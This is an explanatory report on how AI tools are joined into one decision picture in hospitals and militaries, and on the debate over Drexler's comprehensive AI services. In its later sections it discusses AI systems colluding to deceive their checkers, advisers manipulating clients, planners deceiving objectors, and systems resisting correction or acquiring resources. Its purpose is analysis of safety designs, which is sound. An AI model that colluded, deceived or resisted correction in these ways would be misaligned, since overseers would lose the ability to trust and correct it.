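# Combining Many Narrow AI Tools into One Decision Picture: How Such Systems Fail

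## How separate AI tools are joined into one decision picture

Many hospitals, armed forces and companies now run several AI models, each for one job, and connect them so that the person in charge sees a single result. Hospital models may examine scans, compute risks from blood tests or summarize doctors' notes. Military models may label vehicles in satellite images or track ships by radar. A doctor or commander rarely has time to read every output, so software combines them into a ranked list, a map or a score. The method of combining them determines which facts about the original outputs reach that person.

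### Narrow tools, agents and the decision picture

A narrow tool is an AI model built or used for one bounded task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, defines narrow AI more strictly, as a model or system designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. The looser definition is useful because it also covers general models used for a single task, such as a language model that can write essays and computer code but that a hospital uses only to shorten notes.

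An agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps over time in pursuit of a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent adapts its plan as it goes, interacts with its environment and works with little or no human oversight. A program told to keep waiting times under an hour is an agent if it then orders scans, sends messages and revises its plan, whereas an image reader that only returns a probability is not. Agentic risk is the danger that an agent pursues a goal its makers did not intend, including by gaining resources or resisting correction. Casper and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include security against attackers and the stability of groups of agents, but the dispute over joined tools is mainly about the narrower sense.

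A decision picture is the single display, score or recommendation that combines the outputs of several tools for a decision-maker. The idea is older than present-day AI. Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003) gives the US Defense Department's definition of the military version, the common operational picture, as "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command." The same article reports a move towards displays that users define for themselves, so that people would look at different things and then combine their views. An error in a single identical display reaches everyone at once. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.

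### An invented emergency department

A hypothetical hospital emergency department runs four narrow AI tools. One reads chest X-rays and estimates the probability of serious infection. Another estimates the same probability from blood results. A third summarises the notes typed by doctors and nurses. The fourth ranks the waiting patients by urgency, and its list is the decision picture. The senior doctor starts with the patient at the top.

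The patient in bed 12 had an X-ray at six in the morning, and the image reader returned 67%. At seven a junior doctor saw that figure and typed "probable infection" into the notes without looking at the X-ray. At nine a nurse drew blood, and by ten the laboratory score had come back at 14%.

### Chains

In a chain, or pipeline, each tool takes the previous tool's output as its input.

> X-ray → image reader → laboratory risk score → note summariser → ranker → urgency list

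The image reader's 67% is above a set threshold, so the tool passes on the word "infection" instead of the number. The laboratory score combines that word with the blood results and gives a higher risk than the blood results alone would. The summariser condenses the score and the notes into three lines, and the ranker works from those. The three lines leave out the 67%, the time of the X-ray, and the fact that the junior doctor's remark only repeated the image reader's result. Designers can also pass on the probability and the time, but every later tool then needs a place to put them and a rule for using them.

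*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an incident in which a fault early in a chain damaged the final output. The system answered questions by retrieving documents and then generating text from them. An index rebuild shifted the similarity scores used for retrieval, and 40% of the top results became irrelevant. The generator still wrote fluent answers from them. Answer quality fell from 0.82 to 0.59 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, and nobody noticed for eleven days because every component passed its own health checks. One advantage of a chain is that an engineer can trace a fault back link by link if the system stores its intermediate outputs.

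### Votes

In a vote, several tools answer the same question separately and the majority answer wins.

> image reader: yes; laboratory risk score: no; note summariser: yes → two of three → ranker → urgency list

Taking the majority answer of several tools can be more accurate than relying on one. Suppose that each of three tools is correct for 80% of patients and that their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is then correct for about 90% of patients (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If the tools always fail on the same patients, the majority is correct for 80%, no better than one tool. Most real collections of tools presumably fall between these extremes and have correlated errors, which are mistakes that several tools make on the same cases more often than chance would produce.

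A vote only counts the tools' answers, so a yes at 51% confidence counts as much as a yes at 99%, and an answer based on a four-hour-old X-ray counts as much as one based on a fresh blood test. For bed 12, the vote is two to one in favour of urgency, but both yes votes are based on the same X-ray.

### Fusion of evidence

Fusion means combining evidence from several sources about the same thing into one estimate. Much of its vocabulary comes from military sensing. *Data Fusion Lexicon* (White, 1991), a glossary for a US defence research committee, defines two preparatory steps. Alignment puts data on a common time base, in common units and with a common spatial reference. Association determines which reports are about the same object. In the emergency department, alignment means allowing for the three hours between the X-ray and the blood test, and association means checking that both belong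 to the patient in bed 12.

> starting odds × X-ray × blood test × notes → one probability → ranker → urgency list

The calculation can follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose one in four patients with a cough and a fever has a serious infection, so the starting odds are 1 to 3. For each piece of evidence, the program multiplies the odds by how many times more often that evidence turns up in infected patients than in uninfected ones. If this number is 6 for the X-ray finding, 4 for a note of "probable infection", and ½ for the blood test, which counts against infection, the odds are multiplied by 12. They become 12 to 3, a probability of 80%. Unlike the vote, this method takes into account how strong each piece of evidence is.

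But the note contained no evidence of its own. Without it, the product is 3, the odds are even and the probability is 50%. The 30-point difference comes from double counting, which means treating two reports with a common origin as independent. The problem gets worse in a network, because an estimate can pass from station to station and return to its sender, where it appears to be new information. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) describes the result as overconfident and incorrect beliefs across the whole network, which engineers call rumour propagation.

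The usual remedy is provenance, a record of where a piece of information came from, how old it is and how it has been processed. In *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, Llinas, Bowman and colleagues (2004) call this pedigree and define it as whatever information must be attached to a message to keep the receiver's mathematics valid. They also note that most common fusion formulas optimistically assume that all sources are equally reliable.

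In *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that software cannot, in general, work out from the numbers alone whether outputs have a common origin. If a fusion program receives only predictions and their quality scores, no formula can tell whether two identical predictions came from one camera image processed twice or from two separate images. Their own method therefore takes the origin of each output as a separate input. It groups outputs with a common origin, keeps only the lowest level of support within each group, and adds support across groups. In a study of robots working beside people, they multiplied each output up to eightfold within its camera, and all 720 of the method's responses stayed the same for each model they tried, because duplicates do not change a group's minimum. Obtaining correct records of origin is harder, and Jin and colleagues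 warn that separate groups may still not be statistically independent.

Common origin is also a matter of degree. A second doctor who looks at the same X-ray adds something, though less than a second X-ray would. For estimates with normally distributed errors of equal spread and a correlation of ρ between any two, *k* sources are worth

> k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones, according to a formula that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take from the decision theorists Clemen and Winkler. At ρ = 0.5, three sources count as one and a half, and a hundred count as just under two.

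A large language model now often performs the fusion step, combining several texts into one judgement. Shao and colleagues tested how well a simple instruction keeps such a model from double counting. Two sources each gave three reports on a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three pieces of evidence if their errors are independent, as one if they are copies, and as about 1.3 if their correlation is 0.6. The researchers told the models to count each source once, a rule that discards good evidence when the reports are independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol applied it almost exactly in all 744 cases, which moved their answers further from the correct probability on average. The instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were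 copies. The prompts stated how strongly the reports depended on one another, which a hospital would seldom know.

### Coordinators

A coordinator, or orchestrator in engineers' usage, is a program or model that divides a task among tools and assembles their results.

> doctor's question → coordinator ⇄ image reader, laboratory risk score, note summariser, ranker → written assessment

The senior doctor asks who needs attention first. The coordinator calls the ranker, then perhaps the image reader for the patients near the top, then the summariser, and produces a paragraph on each. If the coordinator is an ordinary program, its makers have fixed the order of the calls, and anyone with access to the code can look up what passes between tools. If it is a language model, it may choose the calls case by case. For bed 12 it might request the laboratory score, include the time of the blood test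 and mention that the X-ray is older, but leave the times out for bed 13. It might also run the image reader twice on one X-ray and report that two readings agree. Such a coordinator can preserve more about age, source and uncertainty than a chain of fixed outputs does, but nobody can say beforehand exactly what it will preserve. A coordinator that plans over many steps also comes close to the definition of an agent, though how close is disputed.

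Working systems mix these arrangements. For example, one step in a chain may be a vote, and a coordinator may pass its results to a fusion formula.

### From signals to threats

Military engineers divide fusion into levels, using a scheme from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), the US defence committee behind White's lexicon. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) describes the scheme as the de facto standard. In Llinas and colleagues' version, level 0 estimates signals and features, such as pixel intensities or the pulses of a transmitter. Level 1 estimates single objects, such as a truck, its position and its track. Level 2 estimates relationships among objects, and level 3 estimates their impact on one's own side. Level 3 was originally called "threat assessment" and was later broadened to "impact assessment", according to Steinberg's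 *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*. For example, a system might identify a patch of bright pixels as a truck, several trucks as a convoy, and the convoy as a threat to a bridge. Two further levels deal with managing the process and with the human user.

The upper levels depend on definitions as well as good sensors. Llinas and colleagues point out that one can define a convoy as any cluster of vehicles or as a group with a lead vehicle. Under the second definition, the same trucks without a leader are not a convoy. A commander who sees the word on a map does not see which definition the software used. The levels need not run in strict order, since a program can estimate a threat directly from a single object. Still, designers usually lay out a military system to go from signals to objects, then situations, then threats, and each step replaces measurements with a more abstract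 judgement.

### How separate the tools are

The four hospital tools may share a foundation model, a large general-purpose model from which developers build many applications, even though they have different names and perhaps different vendors. Bengio and colleagues note that developers frequently adapt general-purpose models to particular fields, for example by training them further on a large collection of radiological images. The image reader and the note summariser in the emergency department could both be adaptations of the same model. Records of where the data came from would not show this, because the X-ray and the notes are different data.

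Few large systems consist only of narrow tools. Maven Smart System, the US military's map-based targeting platform, combines computer-vision models that find and label objects with several language tools. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that all of these language tools have so far relied on one company's general model. Even a product with a single name can contain several models and other software. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that joins models of different sizes to a chat interface, web access and other software.

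### Where the positions divide

Some researchers regard collections of bounded tools as a way to get the benefits of advanced AI without the dangers of a single goal-seeking agent. The best-known version is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), Eric Drexler's model of general AI capability as a growing set of bounded services, with agents as only one kind of product. Others expect such collections to gradually become agents, or to fail in ways that none of their parts does. They disagree on several questions. If no single component is an agent, can the coordinator or the whole system still come to behave like one? When several tools agree, how often is that because they are right, and how often because they share a source, a training history or a mistake? Have people using combined pictures in war and medicine caught the errors in them? Would one general model, given the same X-ray, blood test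 and notes, have done better? If the list puts bed 12 in the wrong place, can anyone find out which tool or which join caused the error, and who is accountable for it?

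## The case that bounded services avoid the dangers of agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the fullest case for joined services. Drexler opposed a picture that then dominated writing about AI risk, in which a single system learns to improve itself, overtakes people at everything and pursues a goal of its own across the whole world. He called such a system an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent and argued that people can have everything it could do for them without building one. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), is partly a description of how companies already make AI products and partly advice to carry on that way.

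### From services to general capability

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Examples include translating a sentence and recognising the road ahead for a self-driving car's planning software. Most services have a definite input and output, a deadline, and a limit on computing power.

Developing a new service is itself a set of services: finding out what the client wants, choosing a design, and training, testing, monitoring and upgrading the system. Drexler argues that AI can take over all of them. His first premise is that advances in AI will let people automate every human task bit by bit. His second is that the parts of AI research people still do are human tasks. He concludes that advances in AI will let people automate all of AI research. He presents the first premise as a hypothesis, but anyone who fears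 a superhuman agent already accepts it.

Automated research produces better tools, which speed up research. Earlier writers worried about this feedback loop, but here no program rewrites itself. One service searches for designs, another trains them, and others test them. The product is a fixed piece of software that does not contain the services that made it. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A pool of services that can supply a new service on request has that ability collectively, even if no single service does. Such a pool can also build agents, for example to drive cars, but it can run without them.

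This argument depends largely on separating learning from competence, which go together in people. A car company can collect data from thousands of cars, train one model centrally and send every car the same update. Each car then drives well without learning on the road. The company can test each version before release, knowing that it will not change itself afterwards.

### Why a bounded task gives no motive for taking over

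In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that capable agents with very different final goals would share intermediate goals, such as preserving themselves, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had made a similar argument in about 1990, when he told Drexler that a machine with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess would have a reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

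Drexler accepts this reasoning but points out that it applies only to agents whose final goals concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and greater intelligence would not give it one. Drexler also draws on another of Bostrom's theses, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If so, a system with superhuman intelligence could have the goal of translating one sentence, and grabbing resources would only slow the work down.

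Drexler also argues that optimisation, which many writers had treated as a source of danger in itself, can limit what an AI component is able to do. A racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that did not make it faster. In the same way, he expects developers who want a component to be quick and cheap to remove abilities that its task does not need, leaving it no spare capacity for plans of world domination.

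The argument holds only for tasks with real limits in space, time and scope, and only if developers treat resource use and side effects as things to minimize. Reading one X-ray is such a task, but keeping a hospital's waiting times under an hour is not, because the job never ends and a program can't do it once switched off. Both might be listed as "services" in a product catalogue, so the label doesn't show whether the argument applies.

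Bounded services might still form an unbounded system when combined. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. According to Drexler, people in AI safety had widely assumed that a system of such rational agents must behave as a single agent. He replies that the theorem's conditions are easy to meet, since a program that acts only once cannot make inconsistent choices. There is also no standard way to add up several agents' utilities, and game theory shows that rational agents can end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another available one. A client can also ask one service to criticise another's answer, which would be pointless if the two were one agent. These arguments show that a collection of services need not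 be an agent, but, as Drexler acknowledges, they don't rule out that some collections will become agents.

### Inspection, replacement and human choice

Developers can test components separately, reuse those that work and replace those that fail. Drexler concedes that the inside of a modern neural network is mostly unreadable and may stay so. He places his hopes in the boundaries between components, where developers can decide what information goes in, how much computing power a component gets and whether it keeps any memory between tasks. They can also log which services call which. A system that organises food production would normally call services for cooking and delivery. A call to a service for synthesising nerve poisons should set off an alarm, even if nobody understands the network that made it.

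On this view, people still choose the aims. Drexler sketches an engineering service in which a client describes a need in ordinary language, one component turns the description into a specification, and others generate, simulate and score designs. The client then picks from the results or changes the request. No component has the job of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

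He expects competition to push people out of fast decisions, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares in fractions of a second. He argues that strategy is different because there is time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can equally well suggest excellent options. Many uses of decision pictures fall between these cases. An emergency doctor, for example, has more time to decide than missile defense allows, but much less than a government has when drafting its nuclear strategy.

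Leaving the choice to people helps little if the system manipulates them, and Drexler has a proposal for that as well. Let *P* be the chance that a client follows a piece of advice. Then

> expected result = *P* × (result if followed) + (1 − *P*) × (result if not followed)

If developers train an adviser to maximise the expected result, it can score higher by raising *P*, the probability that its advice is followed, for instance by playing down a risk. If they train it only on the result expected when its advice is followed, *P* drops out and persuasion doesn't raise its score. Drexler adds that the market may undo this benefit, because vendors compete for clients and clients often prefer appealing advice to good advice.

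### When capable systems could collude

Using one AI system to check another fails if the two cooperate against the people relying on them. Many safety researchers assumed that very capable systems would cooperate in this way. Drexler disputed this in 2019 and again, at greater length, in 2022, and he republished the longer version in Drexler (2025), *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He proposes six conditions to make collusion a losing strategy even for a highly intelligent and entirely selfish system, and he thinks designers have ordinary reasons to want each one. The only condition not on his 2019 list is limits on communication.

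| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Ordinary reason for the harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Competing proposals improve the answers |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have opposed jobs |
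| Communication | Any system can reach any other | A few limited channels | Fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repetition and memory | Repeated decisions, visible actions | One-off decisions, mostly hidden actions | A fixed model without memory gives stable results |
| Knowledge of the situation | All systems know how they stand towards one another | Systems lack much of this knowledge | Each system needs only the information for its own task |

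To get a harmful plan past its reviewers, a system would need every critic to keep quiet, including those whose job is to find faults. It cannot send them a message, and it has no record of whether they kept quiet last time. Superhuman systems might not need messages, because each could work out that others like it exist and reason its way to the same conspiracy. Drexler grants them that ability for the sake of argument, but answers that they would also work out that some of the others are unlike them and have opposed jobs, and would see that a joint deception is likely to fail. He has stressed that this argument is separate from the services model and does not assume that anyone limits the systems' intelligence.

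He claims that some arrangements resist collusion, in answer to people who hold that none can, so an example of an arrangement that fails does not refute him. But his claim does not tell a hospital whether its own arrangement resists collusion. The invented emergency department scores poorly on the table because it has only four tools, two of them may be adaptations of the same foundation model, and none has the job of contradicting the others.

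The four tools produced a misleading result for bed 12 without any deception, because one X-ray counted twice. Drexler's conditions address conspiracy, but the third, that the systems differ, matters just as much for innocent errors, and researchers have since measured how often different models make the same mistakes. Drexler partly agrees, since he accepts that copies of one model will give the same answer to the same input, deceptive or not, and that a designer must therefore treat them as a single source for some purposes.

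In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler builds these checks into what he calls an agency architecture. Several models compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose a plan, advised by other models that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps on a fixed budget and schedule, while separate systems monitor the work and report to people. He compares this to how large organisations already run.

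### What language models changed

Drexler's 2019 report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023 he reviewed the report section by section and wrote that progress since its publication had been "strange and rapid". He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but by then a single kind of model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

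Drexler thought the framework had survived. Developers were fitting general models to narrow roles through further training and instructions, so generality had made specialisation easier. But he conceded two points. In 2019 he had argued that combining every ability in one agent would be harder than building separate services. Language models do combine many abilities in one system, and he accepted that this weakened his argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed.

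The other concession is more serious. A language model can imitate many human characters, and with the wrong prompt it can imitate a power-hungry one. The argument from bounded tasks was about what a system has reason to do, but a model needs no reason to act out a plan for world conquest if its prompt invites one. Drexler called the implications far from reassuring.

Drexler's remedy was again structural. He proposed replacing single opaque agents with "open agencies", in which language models play diverse roles under human guidance. The same model might then be the proposer in one place and the critic in another, which is convenient but makes it harder to meet the condition that the systems differ. Drexler replies that developers can make models diverge through training and prompting, though how far they diverge in practice has to be tested.

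### Many small models for the price of a large one

By 2025 Drexler had added an economic argument for specialisation. The cost of training a language model depends mainly on the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and the amount of training text. The best amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the cost rises roughly with the square of the model's size. A model a tenth as large costs about a hundredth as much to train.

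In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) compares a model of 500 billion parameters with sets of smaller models trained on the same computing budget. That budget would train 100 models of 50 billion parameters, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. Together the smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters as the large one, which he takes as a measure of how much information they can hold. They would also produce 10 to 100 times as much output per dollar.

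These figures cover only computing costs, as Drexler points out. Somebody must also decide where a specialist model would help, select its training data and judge its answers. The people who can do this are in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, and few of them know how to train a model. Coordinating the specialists also takes effort. Drexler thinks this explains why companies have mostly put their money into general models, and he expects AI assistants to make both jobs easier, so that cardiologists, say, could build their own cardiology models. The figure for information capacity is probably too high, because ten thousand language models would each have to learn grammar, and much else, separately.

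Large models still act as coordinators in this scheme. Drexler's example is Biomni, a research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He writes that being a generalist becomes another specialised job, like that of the main contractor for an aircraft. He expects progress towards a "hypercapable world" to speed up as such systems come to match the world's detail, task by task.

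Drexler expects models to stop exchanging text and instead pass each other vectors, the strings of numbers in which they represent meaning internally. This prediction is in tension with his case for safety, because people can read text passed between components but cannot read vectors. In 2019 he had suggested training a second network to detect whether an unreadable representation contains a given kind of information. But he excluded representations that hide their content from an inspector, which matter most if systems might collude.

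### How large a service grows

Cheap small models are one reason to expect that services will stay separate. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), which the economist Robin Hanson wrote soon after Drexler's report appeared, offered another. Hanson noticed that Drexler and his critics, including Richard Ngo, agreed on much, including that it is easier to see and control what passes between services than what happens inside them. They disagreed about "lumpiness", meaning how many tasks a single service would combine for efficiency. A service with a very wide scope would be frightening if it had the wrong values.

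Hanson compared this to an old debate about companies. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms, but most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow so large. Economists have found that a firm has more reason to make something itself than to buy it when the thing needs close coordination with the firm's central decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract for it. Where neither applies, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson saw no reason for AI to be an exception. Current machine learning lacks visible structure, but he thought it a great exaggeration to infer that much larger systems would have little structure. He advised anyone who fears big AI firms to remove other things that favour size in the technology industry, such as the fixed costs of complying with regulation and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

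The analogy is useful for identifying tasks that need tight coordination and have results that are hard to specify in advance. Ranking patients by urgency may well be one. Its weakness is that big firms need extra managers and meetings because of their size, while a general model may have no comparable overhead from being able to read notes as well as write code. By 2023 Drexler himself was describing a single large system, the general language model, though one that developers were dividing into bounded roles after training.

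### The dangers Drexler grants

Drexler acknowledged that services have dangers of their own. He expected better services to help people who intend harm, in ways both foreseeable and not yet imagined. They would also disrupt jobs, privacy and military security without any malice, and help companies make products that people enjoy but that leave them worse off. Because automated research could move quickly, these familiar problems might come sooner and be more severe than people expected.

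CAIS also does not rule out an AGI agent. A set of services that can build anything can build such an agent, and more easily than before. Drexler thought somebody would probably do so unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to. He hoped that by then the world would have strong AI services for security and for studying the control problem. He admitted that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he named programs that pursue money without limit as an especially hard case.

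Even without such a program, an economy of AI services would tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, because services that survive and earn money are the ones that spread. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light, and denies that they amount to a will, though that may not reassure the people they affect.

The danger most relevant to decision pictures is that services interact badly. Drexler expected perverse interactions to be routine and found this fairly reassuring, because developers would meet many small failures and learn which designs to avoid. But developers can learn only from failures they notice, and checks on each component did not reveal the retrieval fault that Paul and Nandy describe. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler adds that new combinations of harmless modules can create new risks, and that a coordinator with few abilities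 of its own could direct enormous AI resources. Regulators who look for danger in the largest models would probably miss such a coordinator.

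## The case that services become agents or add up to one

Some critics of Drexler's services model argue that competition will replace bounded tools with agents, because whoever uses agents gets more done. Others argue that the tools can each stay limited and still form something general once enough of them are connected. These arguments call for different precautions. A hospital worried about the first could refuse to buy an agent to run its emergency department, but that would not address the second, because the four tools and their coordinator would already be in place.

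### A dilemma about strength

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) framed the argument from competition as a dilemma. A strong service is hard to make safe on its own, while weak services are easier to make safe but hard to combine into anything that can compete with a single unified agent.

Ngo, a safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, accepted much of the forecast. He thought that AI services could replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. A service might, for instance, learn from court documents to imitate lawyers without understanding law as they do. He doubted what the model said about later stages, because many complex tasks do not split neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations,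 essays and background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the comments.

He accepted modules, since a brain has lobes, but objected to requiring that people specify each module's job, or at least understand it. His reason was that systems that learned a whole task at once ("end to end") were already beating systems that engineers had designed in parts. He also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, a company saves effort by merging them. A merged system that learns new tasks as fast as a person does is no longer a service in Drexler's sense.

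Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, did most of the defending, although he was only half convinced. Shortly before Ngo's comments came out, Shah wrote in his summary of Drexler's report that end-to-end training usually wins. For any given task, he expected modular systems to come first and integrated ones to replace them gradually as data and computing power grew. Drexler told him by email that agents only seem more efficient because of "an illusion of simplicity", since putting all the machinery into one opaque box hides it without removing it.

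A reader of Shah's summary suggested a middle course, in which services stay separate but train together. A single language service could supply a keyboard's autocorrect, a text classifier and a translator, and learn from the errors of all three. Shah thought this could work, but he expected the communication between services to become increasingly hard for people to read. Drexler's case for safety depends largely on people being able to inspect that communication.

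### Who stays in charge

Even if services come first, Ngo expected people to stop having a role in them. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep a chief executive. That leaves a system that decides and acts, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

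Shah replied that it depends on how quickly a decision must be made. He thought people would hand over surgery and quick military reactions, but he tentatively expected them to keep nearly all the important strategic choices, at least until AI had helped to cure cancer or end global poverty. He compared this to how he uses Google Maps, almost always following the directions but checking that they don't lead down a closed road. Such a check takes little time, so a company that skipped it would gain little over its competitors. Ngo answered that a person in this role can only stop the AI, which would make the AI like today's chief executives and people like a board of directors. Shah found this less alarming, because people have much more control over chief executives than they would have over a superintelligent agent.

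The Google Maps comparison works because a driver can see that a road is closed, but a doctor looking at the urgency list cannot see that one X-ray has counted twice for bed 12. A quick check catches only the errors visible in the decision picture, and a thorough check takes the time the tools were supposed to save.

Ngo was also worried about the coordinator, which he called an overseer. It would need a broad understanding of the world to combine modules for unfamiliar tasks, and it would have to monitor a complex plan for as long as the plan ran. Training for such work sets no natural time limit. If the coordinator had a goal, every module would be a means of reaching it. Shah answered that services in Drexler's sense have bounded horizons and that a coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. Ngo had anticipated this answer and wrote that the question would then be how well such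 a divided coordinator could compete. They eventually agreed that the crux was how far complex tasks can be broken into parts, but neither had evidence to settle it.

### Why tools might turn into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued against Holden Karnofsky's older proposal for "tool AI". A tool AI calculates which action would best serve some purpose and shows the result to a person, as Google Maps shows a route. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

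Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one of its steps gets faster. If a person takes a share *h* of the total time and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, then

> overall speed-up = 1 / [*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*]

If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. A firm therefore gains more by removing the supervisor as the program improves.

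Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. In the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. But a chess game produces a clear result within hours, and the program and the player have the same goal. An emergency department gets slower and less certain feedback, so it is harder to tell when the doctor has become a liability. Chess also shows that removing the person doesn't by itself give the machine an open-ended goal, since a program that plays a whole game alone still has no aim beyond the game.

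The essay's more original argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat would learn faster if it could ask for more cats. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

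Drexler's separation of learning from competence is a partial answer, because a system can explore during training. However much AlphaGo explored, it still only played Go. Many of the "actions" in the essay also take place inside a computation, such as deciding which part of an image to examine closely, and a tool can do that without having goals in the outside world. The evidence from language models is mixed. They gained most of their ability by predicting human-written text, which suggests that a system can learn a great deal without acting. But Gwern had thought the possibility that a tool might plan like an agent was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, imitated agents.

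### Which services arrive first

AI safety writer Wei Dai raised a different problem in the comments on Shah's summary. Services that make the world safer may need general reasoning, while a narrow technical problem solver may be enough to make it more dangerous. Dai's example is a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. It would have little data to learn from, and past technologies are a poor guide to new ones. A general reasoner might manage the task, but AI would already have created many risky technologies by the time one existed. The general reasoner could also replace many of the narrow services.

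Shah suggested that developers could add services that look for disruption and for human blind spots. When Dai asked how, Shah admitted that he had no detailed answer, only a general expectation that AI would keep taking on more complex tasks. He pictured these tasks as a tree in which hard questions at the top divide into easier ones further down. Dai replied that the safety services might then sit near the top of the tree or outside it, and that it would be hard to restrict access to the services lower down. Shah agreed.

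Dai also asked what would stop someone from building an agent out of services before people had prepared the strong defences Drexler hoped for. Someone in a hurry could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, and connect both to the internet. If asked to cure cancer, the planner could propose a plan that wiped out humanity and deceived anyone likely to object, even if its work had a time limit. Shah thought a dangerous plan was easier to manage than dangerous motives in the planner itself, because people can read a plan or test it against a model of human approval, but the builder in Dai's scenario had skipped that check to save time.

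Another reader pointed out that Drexler apparently wanted only senior decision-makers to have access to such broad planning, which assumes that responsible organisations develop it first. Dai finally asked whether this was an important crux on which Drexler had failed to argue convincingly. Shah agreed that it was a crux and that the arguments weren't strong enough to persuade everyone, though he thought Drexler had made some arguments in unfamiliar terms. Dai's assembly is now an ordinary product in which a language model drafts a plan and a simple program runs the steps with whatever tools it has. Dai was right that it would be easy to build. Whether the result is dangerous depends on its goal and on what it can access.

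### One model for many jobs

By 2023, training had become so expensive that it made more sense to build one foundation model and adapt it to each job. Drexler's report had given some readers the impression that developers would instead train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate, but by then this looked wrong.

Suppose, with invented figures, that building a model from scratch for one job costs $100 million. A thousand jobs then cost $100 billion, and automation proceeds job by job. If a foundation model costs $5 billion and each adaptation costs $1 million, the same thousand jobs cost $6 billion. Little automation happens until somebody has spent the $5 billion, and then nearly every job becomes affordable to automate at once.

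The answer to Hanson's question about how many tasks one service would combine therefore depends on whether the service is the product or the model behind it. The product may be narrow even though the model is very broad. Only a few firms can afford to make such a model, which may help regulators, but a flaw in it can reappear in every product built on it. Some critics go further and argue that copies of one model have the same training, and largely the same values whatever the prompt, so they resemble a single system more than a market of services.

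Drexler's own writing suggests how he would respond. In a 2018 conference talk published by Effective Altruism, he predicted that developers would eagerly apply general techniques to a growing range of services. *Orchestrating Intelligence* adds evidence that specialised models remain in use. The strongest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, while Drexler puts the best vision models at about two billion or fewer and the best robot-control models at about 100 million.

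This addresses the worry about specialisation better than it addresses the worry about common descent, because Drexler's own argument against collusion depends on the systems being different from one another.

### What coding and office agents show

Agents that write software, search files and handle office work are now widely used, and they are the best available evidence on the argument from competition. They support its first step because, as Gwern predicted, many customers would rather have a job done than be told how to do it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise explains that AI companies build agents because users want them and building them makes business sense.

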